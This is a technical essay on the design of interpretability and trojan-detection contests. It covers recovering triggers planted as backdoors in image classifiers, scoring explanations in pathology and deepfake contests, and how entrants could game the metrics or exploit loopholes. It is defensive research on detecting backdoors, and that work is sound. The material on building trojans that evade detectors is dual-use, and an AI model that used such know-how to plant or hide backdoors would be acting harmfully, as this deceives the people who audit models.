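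The other challenge was to find the four secret triggers "by any means necessary". Entrants had the network and the four target classes (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag). They could make one guess per trojan and had to submit their code and explain how they arrived at the guess. Each trojan had a $1,000 prize, shared among all entrants who guessed it correctly.

An entrant might have been able to find the secret triggers without an interpretability tool, as with the forks, by looking through the validation pictures that the network wrongly assigns to the target class. If the secret triggers are as common as forks, the success rates that Casper and colleagues report imply about six such pictures for the chair and 13 for the potted plant. Guessing the trigger from these pictures would be a good way to find a fault, but it would not be evidence for any explanation method.

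### A hidden rule in a small network

In February 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge using a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He replaced the usual labels with zeros and ones according to a secret rule, which entrants had to recover from the network. They knew that the rule was simple and that the network was 95.58% accurate on test pictures, and they had one picture of the digit 1 as a hint.

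Casper later revealed the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. It adds up the absolute differences in brightness between a picture and the hint, pixel by pixel. The label is 1 if the total is small or large, and 0 if it is in between.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, gave what looks like a different answer. They computed

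similarity = sum over all pixels of x × (c − 0.5)

where x is the brightness of a pixel in the picture and c the brightness of the same pixel in the hint. Their rule assigns 0 to a middle range of similarity and 1 to everything else. It matched the network's own labels on 96.2% of pictures.

The two rules are in fact almost the same. Suppose that every pixel of the hint is either black (c = 0) or white (c = 1). The difference |x − c| is then x for a black pixel and 1 − x for a white one, and in both cases this equals c − 2x(c − 0.5). Adding up all pixels gives

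distance = (number of white pixels in the hint) − 2 × similarity

so a middle range of distance is also a middle range of similarity. The match is only approximate for real digits, which have some grey pixels at their edges. Someone marking the answer by its wording could easily have rejected it, but Casper accepted it.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also explained how the network applies the rule. They found that of the 200 neurons in the layer before the output, 48 respond to pictures resembling the hint, 31 respond to pictures resembling its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. They tested this explanation by replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on another picture for which the explanation predicted a similar value. About 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a correct rule alone, because the test checks the claimed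 mechanism inside the network. One of their most useful tools was feature visualisation, which had done poorly on the inner neurons of the trojaned ImageNet network.

People can find a correct rule by guessing. Casper regretted giving the hint, because it let one person find the rule by playing with the model, without studying its internal workings. As the only judge, he could accept a good answer in an unexpected form, and in a companion challenge on number pairs he accepted a convincing argument that recovering the rule was impractical. But testing a method on one network with one rule isn't enough to measure how often it works, and no single judge could assess hundreds of these answers.

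### Recovering the outline of a trigger

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used thousands of networks and scored entries automatically. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a track called trigger synthesis. Teams received 500 trojaned networks with the answers and 500 for validation, and the final ranking used another 1,000. Each trigger was a rectangle of random coloured pixels in a fixed position. Despite the track's name, teams only had to predict the rectangle's position and shape.

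The score was the intersection over union of the predicted and true rectangles. This is a strict measure. If a team predicts an 8-by-8-pixel patch of the right size but places it three pixels too low and three too far left, the rectangles share 25 pixels and together cover 103, so the score is 24%.

The best team averaged 28.4%, compared with 6.6% and 5.5% for two existing methods. In another track, the best team identified the target class of 98.6% of trojaned networks, so finding out what a trojan does was much easier than finding out what triggers it. Mazeika and colleagues say that a perfect score may be unreachable, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others. They trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which should reduce this problem.

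A correct rectangle would show an engineer where to look, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone could recognise the trigger, and here there was nothing to recognise. Teams could also train a program on the 500 solved examples to predict the coordinates directly. One of the two existing methods did this and performed badly, but a better version could have won without reconstructing a trigger.

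### OWL and the C-index

In two 2026 contests, entrants explain a model they built themselves. In OWL, a pathology contest on the medical imaging platform Grand Challenge, models estimate how patients' diseases will progress. According to Grand Challenge's *Evaluation* page, the contest scores a model's explanations only if its C-index on hidden patients is above 0.65.

The C-index, or concordance index, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk:

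C-index = (pairs in which the patient with the earlier event has the higher predicted risk) / (all pairs for which the order of events is known)

In an invented example, patient A dies after one year, B after two and D after four, while C leaves the study alive after three. The order of deaths is known for every pair except C and D, since C may have died before or after D. If the predicted risks are 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.3 for D, the model ranks every known pair correctly except B and C. Its C-index is therefore four out of five, or 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5 for random predictions.

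A score of 0.65 is modest, because a model that ordered 30% of pairs correctly and the rest at random would reach it (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). The organisers argue that below this threshold the signal is too weak for an explanation to mean much. That is reasonable for a contest meant to reveal something about disease. But an explanation of a useless model can still be faithful, and the threshold excludes a good explanation method if its developers are bad at predicting survival.

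Models that qualify go through three further assessments. A program removes the regions that an attribution map marks as important and compares the change in output with the change from removing random regions. At least three AI experts review each submission's manuscript, code, maps and reports for clarity, novelty, scientific plausibility and risk of hallucination, among other criteria. At least two practising pathologists or trainees per submission then judge selected cases for clinical meaning and fit with the image. The final score is a weighted sum, but the evaluation page does not list the weights or any results.

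The removal test checks faithfulness, within the limits of all such tests, but the panels can favour unfaithful explanations. If a model recognised high-risk patients by the staining of slides from one hospital, a map that showed this would look clinically meaningless, and pathologists might prefer a map of tumour cells that the model hardly used. The panels are more likely to catch the problem if they seriously apply their own criterion of whether the explanation helps them question the prediction.

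### Written explanations of fake images

The second contest, at the ACM Multimedia conference, has published results. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which a system decides whether a picture is real or fake and writes two explanations, a detailed one for experts and a simple one for everyone else. Teams had 560,000 pictures for training and validation, and the organisers scored the finalists on 200,000 hidden ones.

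The score compares the explanations with reference texts in two ways. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, using a language model's numerical representation of their words. BERTScore can miss serious mistakes. If the reference mentions an impossible shadow under a cup and the submission puts it under a chair, most of the wording still matches. The organisers therefore also use a language model to list the objects and pieces of evidence in each text and check which ones appear in the other. Suppose the reference names a cup and a hand, and the submission names a cup, a chair and a lamp. One of the submission's three objects is right (precision 1/3), and it covers one of the reference's two (recall 1/2), so its F1 score for objects is 0.4. The grounding score is the average of the scores for objects and evidence.

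A team called Pixel Sleuth came first with 0.7612 out of 1, ahead of Antvengers with 0.7549. Antvengers was slightly better at detecting fakes, and Pixel Sleuth had the better explanations.

Neither measure tests whether an explanation describes what the detector relied on. The references describe visible signs that a picture is fake, such as a malformed object, but a detector might recognise fakes by a faint pattern of noise that an image generator leaves behind. A faithful explanation would mention the noise and score close to zero for grounding, while an explanation that described the malformed object would score well even if the detector had not used it.

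*Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (Dragar, Peer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with this separation. Its detector passes only the word "real" or "fake" to a second model, which uses the picture to write reasons for that verdict. The text can match the detector's actual reasons only by coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that when the detector is wrong, the second model produces evidence for the wrong answer. The entry ranked seventh on the live leaderboard and first for the BERTScore of its detailed explanations. The third-placed finalist also generated explanations separately for each class, according to *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026).

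Dragar and colleagues also trained their writing models on parts of the contest's formula. A model wrote several explanations for the same picture, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. For detailed explanations, this raised BERTScore from 0.686 to 0.712 and grounding from 0.310 to 0.341, although grounding was not part of the training. For simple explanations, the official score rose, mainly because of its readability component, but the texts became shorter and more repetitive, and words such as "sticker" and "doll" appeared too often.

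### Comparing the designs

| Contest | What earns points | What entrants know beforehand | Who judges | How to score well without a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, disclosed trojans | People pick the right trigger | All twelve triggers | 100 survey participants | Adjust the method until the known triggers appear |
| SaTML, secret trojans | Naming the trigger | The target classes | The organisers | Guess from the network's mistakes |
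| MNIST challenge | Recovering the rule | A hint and the network's accuracy | Casper | Find the rule by trial and error |
| Trigger synthesis, 2022 | Overlap with the true rectangle | 500 solved examples | A program | Predict the coordinates without reconstructing the trigger |
| OWL | Removal test and expert ratings | The criteria | A program and two panels | Present a plausible map of tissue that the model hardly uses |
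| Deepfake challenge | Detection and similarity to reference texts | Solved examples and the formula | Programs, including a language model | Describe the visible flaw, whatever the detector reacted to |

In the SaTML challenges and trigger synthesis, all entrants explain networks supplied by the organisers, who know what they planted in them. The table doesn't show this advantage. In OWL and the deepfake challenge, each team explains a different model, and nobody knows what that model relies on. A team may therefore score higher because its model is better, its model is easier to explain, or its explanation is better.

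### Hidden answers and repeated attempts

Keeping the triggers secret is the simplest way to protect against methods being tuned to them, but four secret triggers are too few to rank methods precisely. A method with a 75% chance of finding each trigger would find all four 32% of the time and two or fewer 26% of the time.

The SaTML organisers could have included more hidden cases in the main challenge. Entrants had to submit their code anyway, so after the deadline the organisers could have planted twelve new triggers in another network and run every entry's code on it. This would have required only one more round of fine-tuning for the whole competition. Methods that depend on careful manual adjustment would do worse under this design, which is a fair result for a debugging tool.

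Entrants can learn about hidden answers from their scores if they can submit often enough. In the 2022 track, teams could make five submissions a day during validation, according to CodaLab's competition page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). A team could test up to 450 versions over the 90 days from 19 July to 16 October. Only five submissions counted in the final phase, which used networks that teams had not been scored on before.

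The SaTML rules allowed one guess per secret trojan but did not limit attempts at the main challenge. A method exactly as good as the 49% record has about a 50% chance of beating it in a new survey. With five independent surveys, its chance of beating the record at least once would be 97%. Allowing one survey per team, or requiring a margin of a few points, would prevent this.

Narrow margins also affect prizes. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the top two teams in trigger synthesis scored 28.4% and 28.1%. The competition's *Prizes* page lists $5,000 for first place and $2,000 for second. If scores on individual networks have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 networks has a standard error of 0.9 points, three times the gap between the teams.

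### Checking code, and what it misses

The 2022 organisers also prohibited teams from training additional trojaned networks, so that those with more computing power would not have an unfair advantage. They trusted teams to follow this rule during the contest, then checked the winners' code by hand.

Participants still found shortcuts. One day after validation began, the co-organiser Mantas Mazeika posted *Addition to the competition rules* (2022) in response to a loophole in the trojan detection track. It banned features unrelated to what a network had learned, such as a counter in its file that records the number of training batches. If the organisers had trained the trojaned networks for longer than the clean ones, this counter could have revealed which networks were trojaned. The organisers updated the validation set five days later, according to the competition's website, Trojan Detection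 Challenge (2022).

The metric was also flawed because it rewarded pushing detectors below chance. In a track for building trojans that are hard to detect, teams ranked higher by lowering the scores of three detectors, where 50% is chance, and they pushed two of them below 50%. A detector that scores 30% is wrong more often than right, so reversing its verdicts gives 70% and makes the trojans easy to detect again. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries were still better than existing methods after accounting for this.

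Reviewers can find a forbidden counter by reading a team's code, but they can't tell from the code how many settings the team tried before choosing one to submit, or which answers the team had in mind.

### The cost of scoring an entry

A survey of 100 people costs $295 before fees at the rate Colin and colleagues paid their participants. A contest could afford this for a handful of entries, but the Trojan Detection Challenge received 1,210 submissions from 70 teams. Running the survey for each submission would have cost about $357,000, seven times the contest's $50,000 prize fund. Contests with human judges therefore need strict limits on submissions or a qualifying round. OWL's C-index threshold also reduces the amount of judging, because its experts only have to review submissions that pass.

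Automatic scoring allows many more attempts, but the measure that takes the least computation may not be the most informative. The organisers of the deepfake challenge left the grounding score off the live leaderboard because it took too much computation. Teams could see their BERTScore throughout the contest and improve it. When Dragar and colleagues' entry received its full score afterwards, its grounding score was 0.345, below that of all five finalists, and its overall score fell from 0.791 to 0.677. Computing the grounding score on a random sample of 2,000 pictures would have taken a hundredth of the computation and given teams a much better idea of their final result.

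### Combining several scores

When a competition ranks entries by a weighted sum, the choice of weights can change the winner. Suppose one OWL submission scores 0.8 on the removal test and 0.5 with each panel, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the three assessments have equal weights, the second submission, which the experts prefer, wins by 0.67 to 0.60. If the removal test counts for half, the first, which is more faithful, wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The first wins whenever the test's weight is above 43%, so entrants need to know the weights before they decide what to build.

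Narang and colleagues published the scoring weights for their deepfake competition. Detection counts for half of the final score and explanations for the other half, with grounding making up 60% of the explanation half. The table shows how much each component counts towards the final score and how much it separated the five finalists.

| Component | Weight | Gap between best and worst finalist | Effect on the final score |
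|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Grounding | 30% | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| BERTScore, detailed explanation | 10% | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| BERTScore, simple explanation | 7% | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Readability, simple explanation | 3% | 0.050 | 0.001 |

Grounding affected the finalists' ranking more than detection did, despite its smaller weight, because the teams differed more in grounding. The BERTScore of the detailed explanations made almost no difference. Without grounding, as on the live leaderboard, HIT VIRLAB would have beaten Team1 by 0.821 to 0.813. In the final ranking, Team1 came fourth with 0.738 and HIT VIRLAB fifth with 0.725. HIT VIRLAB was also the team whose writing model received the detector's internal features, so its explanations could at least have reflected what the detector had computed, but the scoring formula does not reward this.

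## The 2024 competition's entries and results

Four teams submitted new methods to the SaTML competition's main challenge. MIT CSAIL ranked RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and five colleagues at UNIST, a South Korean university, first, and it set a new record. FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, came second. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford, came third. Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of the company Leap Laboratories, came fourth. All four teams also tried to guess the secret triggers, as did Hieu Minh Nguyen of Apart Research, who used the existing method SNAFUE.

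The search for a trigger starts from the target class, so each team needed a way to keep that class's ordinary features, such as a cicada's wings, from hiding the trigger.

### A generator that avoids the target class

RFLA-Gen2 extends RFLA-Gen, which retrains an image generator until its patches push the classifier towards the target class. According to the competition report by Casper and colleagues, the new version works roughly as follows.

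1. The generator BigGAN draws a patch, and a program pastes it into a photograph.
2. The trojaned network classifies the result. The program computes a loss that is high if the network gives the target class a low probability, and also if the patch looks like the target class.
3. The program adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the loss and repeats the first two steps many times.
4. After several training runs, the team ranks the patches by how confident they make the network in the target class.
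5. For natural-feature trojans, the team also looks at the class the network gives to the patch itself, and checks whether the trojaned network confuses that class with the target.

The team finds these confusions by comparing the network's predictions with those of a clean model. In an invented example, the trojaned network labels 10 of the 50 validation pictures of wooden spoons as lawn mowers, and the clean model labels none as lawn mowers. Both networks label five tractors as lawn mowers. Only the confusion with wooden spoons is new, so a patch that the network classifies as a wooden spoon is a promising candidate. A patch that it classifies as a tractor probably looks a bit like a lawn mower.

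The comparison could reveal some triggers without any generated pictures. Yun's team guessed "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" for two secret triggers, which were a spoon and a potted plant. Both guesses are ImageNet classes, so the team may have taken them from its list of confused classes, but a generator trained on ImageNet would also tend to draw those classes. The team's third guess, "carrot", is not an ImageNet class and probably came from the patches.

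### A search, a caption and a new drawing

FEUD ("feature embeddings using diffusion") has three stages, which Moore and Shriver (2024), in *FEUD*, describe alongside their code.

The first stage searches for a patch by adjusting its pixels, as in the adversarial patch method. The loss penalises resemblance to the target class, measured against five characteristic pictures of that class. The search also favours smooth areas and strong contrast. In the second stage, a captioning tool based on CLIP describes the patch in words. In the third, a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, redraws the patch guided by the caption.

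Moore and Shriver published the captions for all twelve disclosed trojans. The table paraphrases them.

| Trigger | Target class | What FEUD's caption describes |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | bullfrog | a yellow thing with a face |
| Clownfish | albatross | a clownfish in water |
| Green star | orangutan | a green star |
| Strawberry | goose | a fruit with a bite missing |
| Jaguar (style) | vizsla | a dog on grass with a toy |
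| Elephant skin (style) | ice cream | a plate of food with bananas |
| Jellybeans (style) | ruler | a dog in a basket with a cake |
| Wood grain (style) | capuchin | birds on a branch |
| Fork | cicada | a fork on a plate |
| Apple | bucket | a person holding something blue and green |
| Sandwich | cellphone | a hamburger with lettuce and tomato |
| Donut | spoonbill | three donuts in a bag |

Four of the twelve captions name the trigger outright, and those for the smiley, the strawberry and the sandwich come close. The other five, including the captions for all four styles, miss it. The penalty for resembling the target class doesn't always work either, because a vizsla is a dog and a plate with bananas could well be a banana split.

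Casper and colleagues say FEUD produced the most realistic pictures of any entry. That realism is useful when the caption is right. But the diffusion model works only from the patch and the caption, so a wrong caption can turn a vague patch into a sharp picture of the wrong thing, which makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. A simple safeguard would be to paste each redrawn picture into photographs and discard it if the classifier no longer favours the target class.

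### Ranking words

TextCAVs gives its explanation in words. It needs a concept activation vector for each word, in the same space as the classifier's activations h just before the last layer. CLIP turns a word into a list of numbers, t, and a linear map A converts that list into the vector:

v(word) = A × t(word)

CLIP and the classifier each turn a photograph into a list of numbers. A program uses photographs to train a map, A, that converts CLIP's list into the classifier's list, h, as accurately as possible. Because CLIP places pictures and texts in the same space, a map that works for photographs of forks should also work for the word "fork".

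The classifier has no activations for a text, so this step cannot learn from texts directly. Nicolson and colleagues therefore train a second map, B, in the opposite direction and penalize any change in a list that passes through both maps. For texts, B × A × t should be close to t.

As with other concept activation vectors, the sensitivity of class k to the word is the dot product of v with the gradient of the class score, which at this layer is simply w(k):

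sensitivity(word, k) = w(k) · v(word)

No picture of the concept is necessary, so a user can test a new word almost immediately. Sorting by sensitivity alone would mostly give ordinary words such as "insect", however. For the competition, Nicolson ranked the words by how much the sensitivity differs from that of a clean model:

difference(word) = sensitivity in the trojaned network − sensitivity in the clean model

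The following numbers are invented. Real CLIP lists have hundreds of numbers, but here each has only two, a and b. The map A is

first entry of v = 2a + b  
second entry of v = 2b − a

For "cicada", the clean network has weights (2, −1) and the trojaned network has weights (2, 0.5). For simplicity, both networks share the same map.

| Word | CLIP list (a, b) | Vector v | Clean model | Trojaned network | Difference |
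|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| fork | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| plate | (0.2, 0.7) | (1.1, 1.2) | 1.0 | 2.8 | +1.8 |

The trojaned network's sensitivity to "fork", for instance, is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. "Wing" ranks first by sensitivity in that network alone, but ranking by the difference puts "fork" first and "wing" last. "Plate" comes second because its CLIP list resembles that of "fork", and the ranking doesn't show whether the network also reacts to plates.

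In the competition, Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class, removed duplicates and wordy phrases, and submitted the five highest-ranked words for each target class. Both the word list and the map limit what the method can find. In their later paper, Nicolson and colleagues trained the maps on a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures, or about 256,000. If forks appear in about one picture in 1,500, as they did in the benchmark's poisoned data, some 170 of those pictures contain a fork, but almost none contain a pasted smiley. The map would have to generalize from other pictures to the trojaned network's representation of a smiley, so the method may well suit natural features better than patches.

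### Showing more than the strongest feature

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) introduced a form of feature visualisation that adjusts the pixels of a random picture directly, without an image generator. The method first changes the picture until the network assigns every class about the same probability. It then raises the target class's score over 512 steps, while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step it randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the picture, much as the adversarial patch method does with its patches.

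These weak assumptions about what a picture looks like are meant to keep the result faithful to the network. To check this, Tagade and Rumbelow compared the network's activations for their pictures with its average activations for 100 photographs of the same class. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the activations rank in the same order in both. On an eighteen-layer network, the generated pictures averaged 0.54, individual photographs of the class 0.50, and photographs of other classes 0.41.

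This is good evidence that the pictures produce natural activations. But a high correlation is the wrong goal when searching for a trojan. Photographs of cicadas seldom contain forks, so a picture with activations typical of cicadas will probably show a cicada rather than a fork. The researchers also used this correlation to choose the strength of the random changes, trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class.

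For the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow added a diversity objective, which encourages the pictures for a class to show different features. They also replaced the class score with cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of vectors but not their magnitudes.

The second change could help if the method compares h with the class weights. For example, suppose wings have a weight of 3 for "cicada" and forks have a weight of 2, and a picture's total activation is limited to one unit.

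| Contents of the picture | Class score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Wings only | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Forks only | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| 60% wings, 40% forks | 2.6 | 1 |

Maximizing the score would produce only images of wings, while maximizing cosine similarity would also produce images of the forks. In practice, the stronger features still tended to hide the trojans. Tagade and Rumbelow expect reliable results to require larger batches of images and careful tuning of the diversity objective, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

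### The new record

With only ten pictures per trojan, RFLA-Gen2 beat the 49% that all nine earlier methods achieved together. Casper and colleagues do not state its average in their text, but it is probably no higher than about 71%, the most a method could score without revealing the styles.

It is unclear whether any of the other three entries also passed 49%. MIT CSAIL calls all four successful. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* promised authorship of the report both to entrants who beat the old record and to those who found secret triggers, so authorship doesn't show that an entry beat the record.

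Casper and colleagues report that in any pairing of the four methods, including those with the record holder, each method did better than the other on at least one trojan. They see this as encouraging for combining methods. A survey showing participants the pictures and words from all four entries would have directly tested whether combining them helps.

### Guesses for the secret triggers

The second challenge required each team to name the trigger without a list of options. The table shows the guesses, with the wrong ones in italics.

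| Trigger | Target class | Success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | wooden spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon |
| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | carrot | carrot | *basket* | carrot | *barrel* |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | chair | chair | chair | chair | *white dog* |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | flowerpot | potted plant | potted plant | *Christmas tree* | *boxing gloves* |
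| **Correct** | | | **4** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right. A team would rarely guess by chance that a carrot makes a network classify an image as a drum, so the teams clearly had information about the network. Triggers with stronger associations were not easier to find, since the carrot and the potted plant had the highest success rates but the fewest correct guesses.

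Three of the five wrong guesses seem to come from the target class rather than the trigger. Barrels and many baskets are shaped roughly like drums, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. This suggests that it was often hard to separate the trigger from the class, even when the pictures were recognisable. SNAFUE had been among the best methods in the benchmark's survey, where participants chose from eight options. Nguyen had no such list to help rule out a barrel, although one person's four guesses are weak evidence about the method.

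The scores also depend on how strictly the organisers marked the guesses. They accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" but not "Christmas tree", though a Christmas tree is also a plant and often stands in a pot. They list FEUD's last guess as "potted plant", but in their own account Moore and Shriver give it as "plant", a much broader answer that also covers trees and lawns. If only the exact trigger had counted, TextCAVs would have been the only method to find all four.

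"Flowerpot" might be the more accurate answer, because the network could have learned to react to the pot. The organisers could have checked this by running the network on pictures of empty pots and of plants without pots.

### What the entrants already knew

Knowing the twelve main triggers could help entrants even if they didn't hand-pick their best-looking pictures. FEUD's code, for example, has settings for the size and starting colour of the patch, the number of steps and an optional starting picture. The default size is 64 by 64 pixels, the same as the benchmark's patches, whereas someone examining an unfamiliar network would have to guess the size.

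RFLA-Gen2's check for confused classes applies only to natural-feature trojans, so the user has to know what kind of trojan to look for. Even in the secret challenge, entrants knew that all four triggers were natural features.

The results on the secret triggers give some idea of how much this knowledge mattered. For the four disclosed natural features, FEUD's captions name the fork and the donut, come close to the sandwich and miss the apple. The team got three of the four secret ones right. If the method had worked only on triggers the team already knew, it should have done much worse on the secret ones. The comparison is rough because it compares a program's captions with guesses people made after studying the pictures. Patches and styles can't be checked this way, since none of the secret triggers were of those kinds.

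The secret triggers were also easier to guess because all eight natural features, disclosed and secret, are among the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a dataset that researchers often use to train object detectors. The makers had used a detector to find the pictures they relabelled. An entrant who noticed that forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts are all in COCO could have tested only COCO's 80 object names with TextCAVs, instead of thousands of words. There is no sign in the competition report that anyone did so. A future contest could make guessing harder by choosing triggers from a much larger vocabulary.

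### The advantage of a clean model

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, the two methods that found all four secret triggers, were also the only two that compared the trojaned network with a clean model. The comparison may have helped them, but the evidence is weak. If the five scores in the table had been assigned to the five entries at random, these two would have had a one in ten chance of receiving the top two scores. FEUD and Prototype Generation also came within one guess of a perfect result without using a clean model. Running RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs again without the comparison would show how much they depend on it.

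The benchmark's makers only briefly fine-tuned a ready-made network, so the original network provides an almost ideal comparison. An auditor would have a similar comparison if a company had adapted a public network and said which one. The auditor would have no suitable clean model if the company had trained its network from scratch, or if the public network already had the fault.

The auditor could then train a substitute on other data. Neither method requires the two networks to have matching neurons, because RFLA-Gen2 compares predicted classes and TextCAVs compares sensitivities to words. For TextCAVs, the auditor would have to train a separate map for each network and put the sensitivities on a common scale. But two networks trained on different data also differ in many harmless ways, which could make the trigger hard to identify.

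Having a clean model does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Visualizations* (2022) tested whether several visualisation methods give different results for normal networks and networks with unusual training, such as planted trojans. The methods detected networks with very abnormal behaviour but struggled with subtler cases. They also often failed to identify the inputs that caused the behaviour.

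FEUD's five pictures of the target class are a less demanding alternative. They can help the search avoid features that normally appear in the class, but they can't show which features a clean network would use. If an ordinary network associates bullfrogs with water lilies and none of the five pictures contains a water lily, FEUD might present one as the trigger.

Nicolson and colleagues have since tested TextCAVs on a planted fault that was visible even without a comparison. They used MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with atelectasis therefore had a device, and a network trained on these X-rays could use the device as a shortcut. They also trained a second network on the complete data.

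For each network, TextCAVs ranked 5,000 sentences from the medical reports by sensitivity, and the researchers labelled the top 50 for atelectasis.

| Top 50 sentences for atelectasis | Complete data | Biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Sentences about atelectasis | 28 | 2 |

An auditor with only the biased network would see many sentences about tubes and have good reason to be suspicious. The comparison also shows that a quarter of the sentences concern devices even without the planted bias. This case was unusually easy because the shortcut was perfectly reliable in the training data and the medical reports contained plenty of sentences about devices. A weaker bias might add only a few such sentences, and an auditor would then need to know how many to expect without it.

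Some of the highly ranked sentences had no obvious connection to their class. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use unexpected features, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy. Running the classifier on pictures with and without the thing a sentence describes would show whether the fault is in the classifier or the method.

### Related methods since the competition

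Moore and Shriver made no changes to FEUD's public code between April 2024 and April 2025. *DISTIL* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to reconstruct triggers, but at an earlier stage than FEUD does. The paper criticises methods that search through all possible pixels, because the result may be a meaningless pattern that happens to change the network's output. FEUD's first stage has this weakness. In DISTIL, the classifier guides the diffusion model while it generates candidate triggers, so the classifier influences the final picture, unlike in FEUD's last stage.

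*Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) addresses the reverse of the TextCAVs problem, using CLIP to find words for existing concept activation vectors. In one test, the researchers made a vector for each class of two small image datasets, and the method found fitting words among 20,000 candidates. This could help with TextCAVs' limited word list, since a user would not have to think of "fork" before testing it. However, the results depend on how well CLIP recognises the pictures, and the researchers chose datasets on which CLIP does well (96.2% and 87.2% accuracy).

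*ProDG* (2026) has a similar aim to Prototype Generation. It creates typical pictures for a class using only a trained network, for fields such as healthcare where the original data are confidential. The usual ways of judging such pictures may not suit a search for faults. *VITAL*, for instance, checks whether CLIP assigns a generated picture to the class it was made for. By that measure, a picture of a fork for the faulty cicada class would count as a failure.

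## Whether success on planted concepts carries over to real faults

A method that reveals the planted fork might still miss most real faults. The fork is a single association with one class and has nothing to do with real cicadas, and everyone who looks for it knows that it exists and which class it affects. A fault that a classifier learns from ordinary data may be weak, spread over many features, or mixed with cues that the classifier ought to use, and often nobody knows there is a fault to find.

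Not knowing the class makes the search much larger. At ten pictures per class, checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes means looking at 10,000 pictures instead of ten. A fault is also harder to notice when a classifier mixes spurious concepts with relevant ones. A fork stands out in pictures for "cicada", but if a classifier relied too heavily on tree bark, pictures of bark would look normal next to pictures of wings. Such mixtures seem to be common. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that the networks it examines base many decisions on both relevant and spurious concepts.

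Some real faults are strong, though. Some photographs of skin lesions contain coloured calibration patches, which tend to accompany benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a classifier for a collection of 29,967 such photographs. When the researchers inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised, it misclassified 74.9% of them, whereas the planted fork works on only 30.8% of pictures. The researchers' concept generator produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the patches. They still needed labels for the patches to decide which concepts to filter out, and retraining on the filtered data lowered the error rate only to 59.9%.

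### What an easy test can show

In their competition report, Casper and colleagues concede that not all real bugs resemble trojans, but argue that trojans offer "a basic sanity check". This suggests that failing the test should count for more than passing it. *Auditing Visualizations*, which tests whether explanations reveal abnormal networks, argues that because its tests are easy, passing them supports no strong conclusion, while failing them is strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough.

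For example, suppose that half of all methods are useful for finding real faults, and that 90% of the useful methods and 60% of the useless ones pass an easy test. A pass then raises the chance that a method is useful from 50% to only 60%, but a failure lowers it to 20%.

However, Casper and colleagues say in the benchmark paper that it is unclear how far failure on their trojans counts against a method. Their caution is justified, because the test is easier than real debugging in some ways but not all. For example, SNAFUE can't show a smiley if its collection of photographs contains none, but it might still find faults that involve ordinary objects. Failure to reveal the fork counts more against a method, since forks do appear in photographs.

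### When the user does not suspect the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work for someone with no particular fault in mind. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted faults by adding a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

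They then added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how many switched to the planted class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. The natural-feature trojans in the benchmark of Casper and colleagues had success rates of 17.6% to 42.8%, which would fall between these limits. Adebayo and colleagues' cues were therefore stronger, which should have made them easier to find.

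An unsuspecting user would probably have only pictures without the cue. On such pictures, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from a network that relied on the cue with maps from a normal one, using a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1. When the cue was a tag on hand X-rays, three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 and guided backpropagation scored 0.75. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. By their own rule of thumb, however, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But the comparison has no baseline, and maps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

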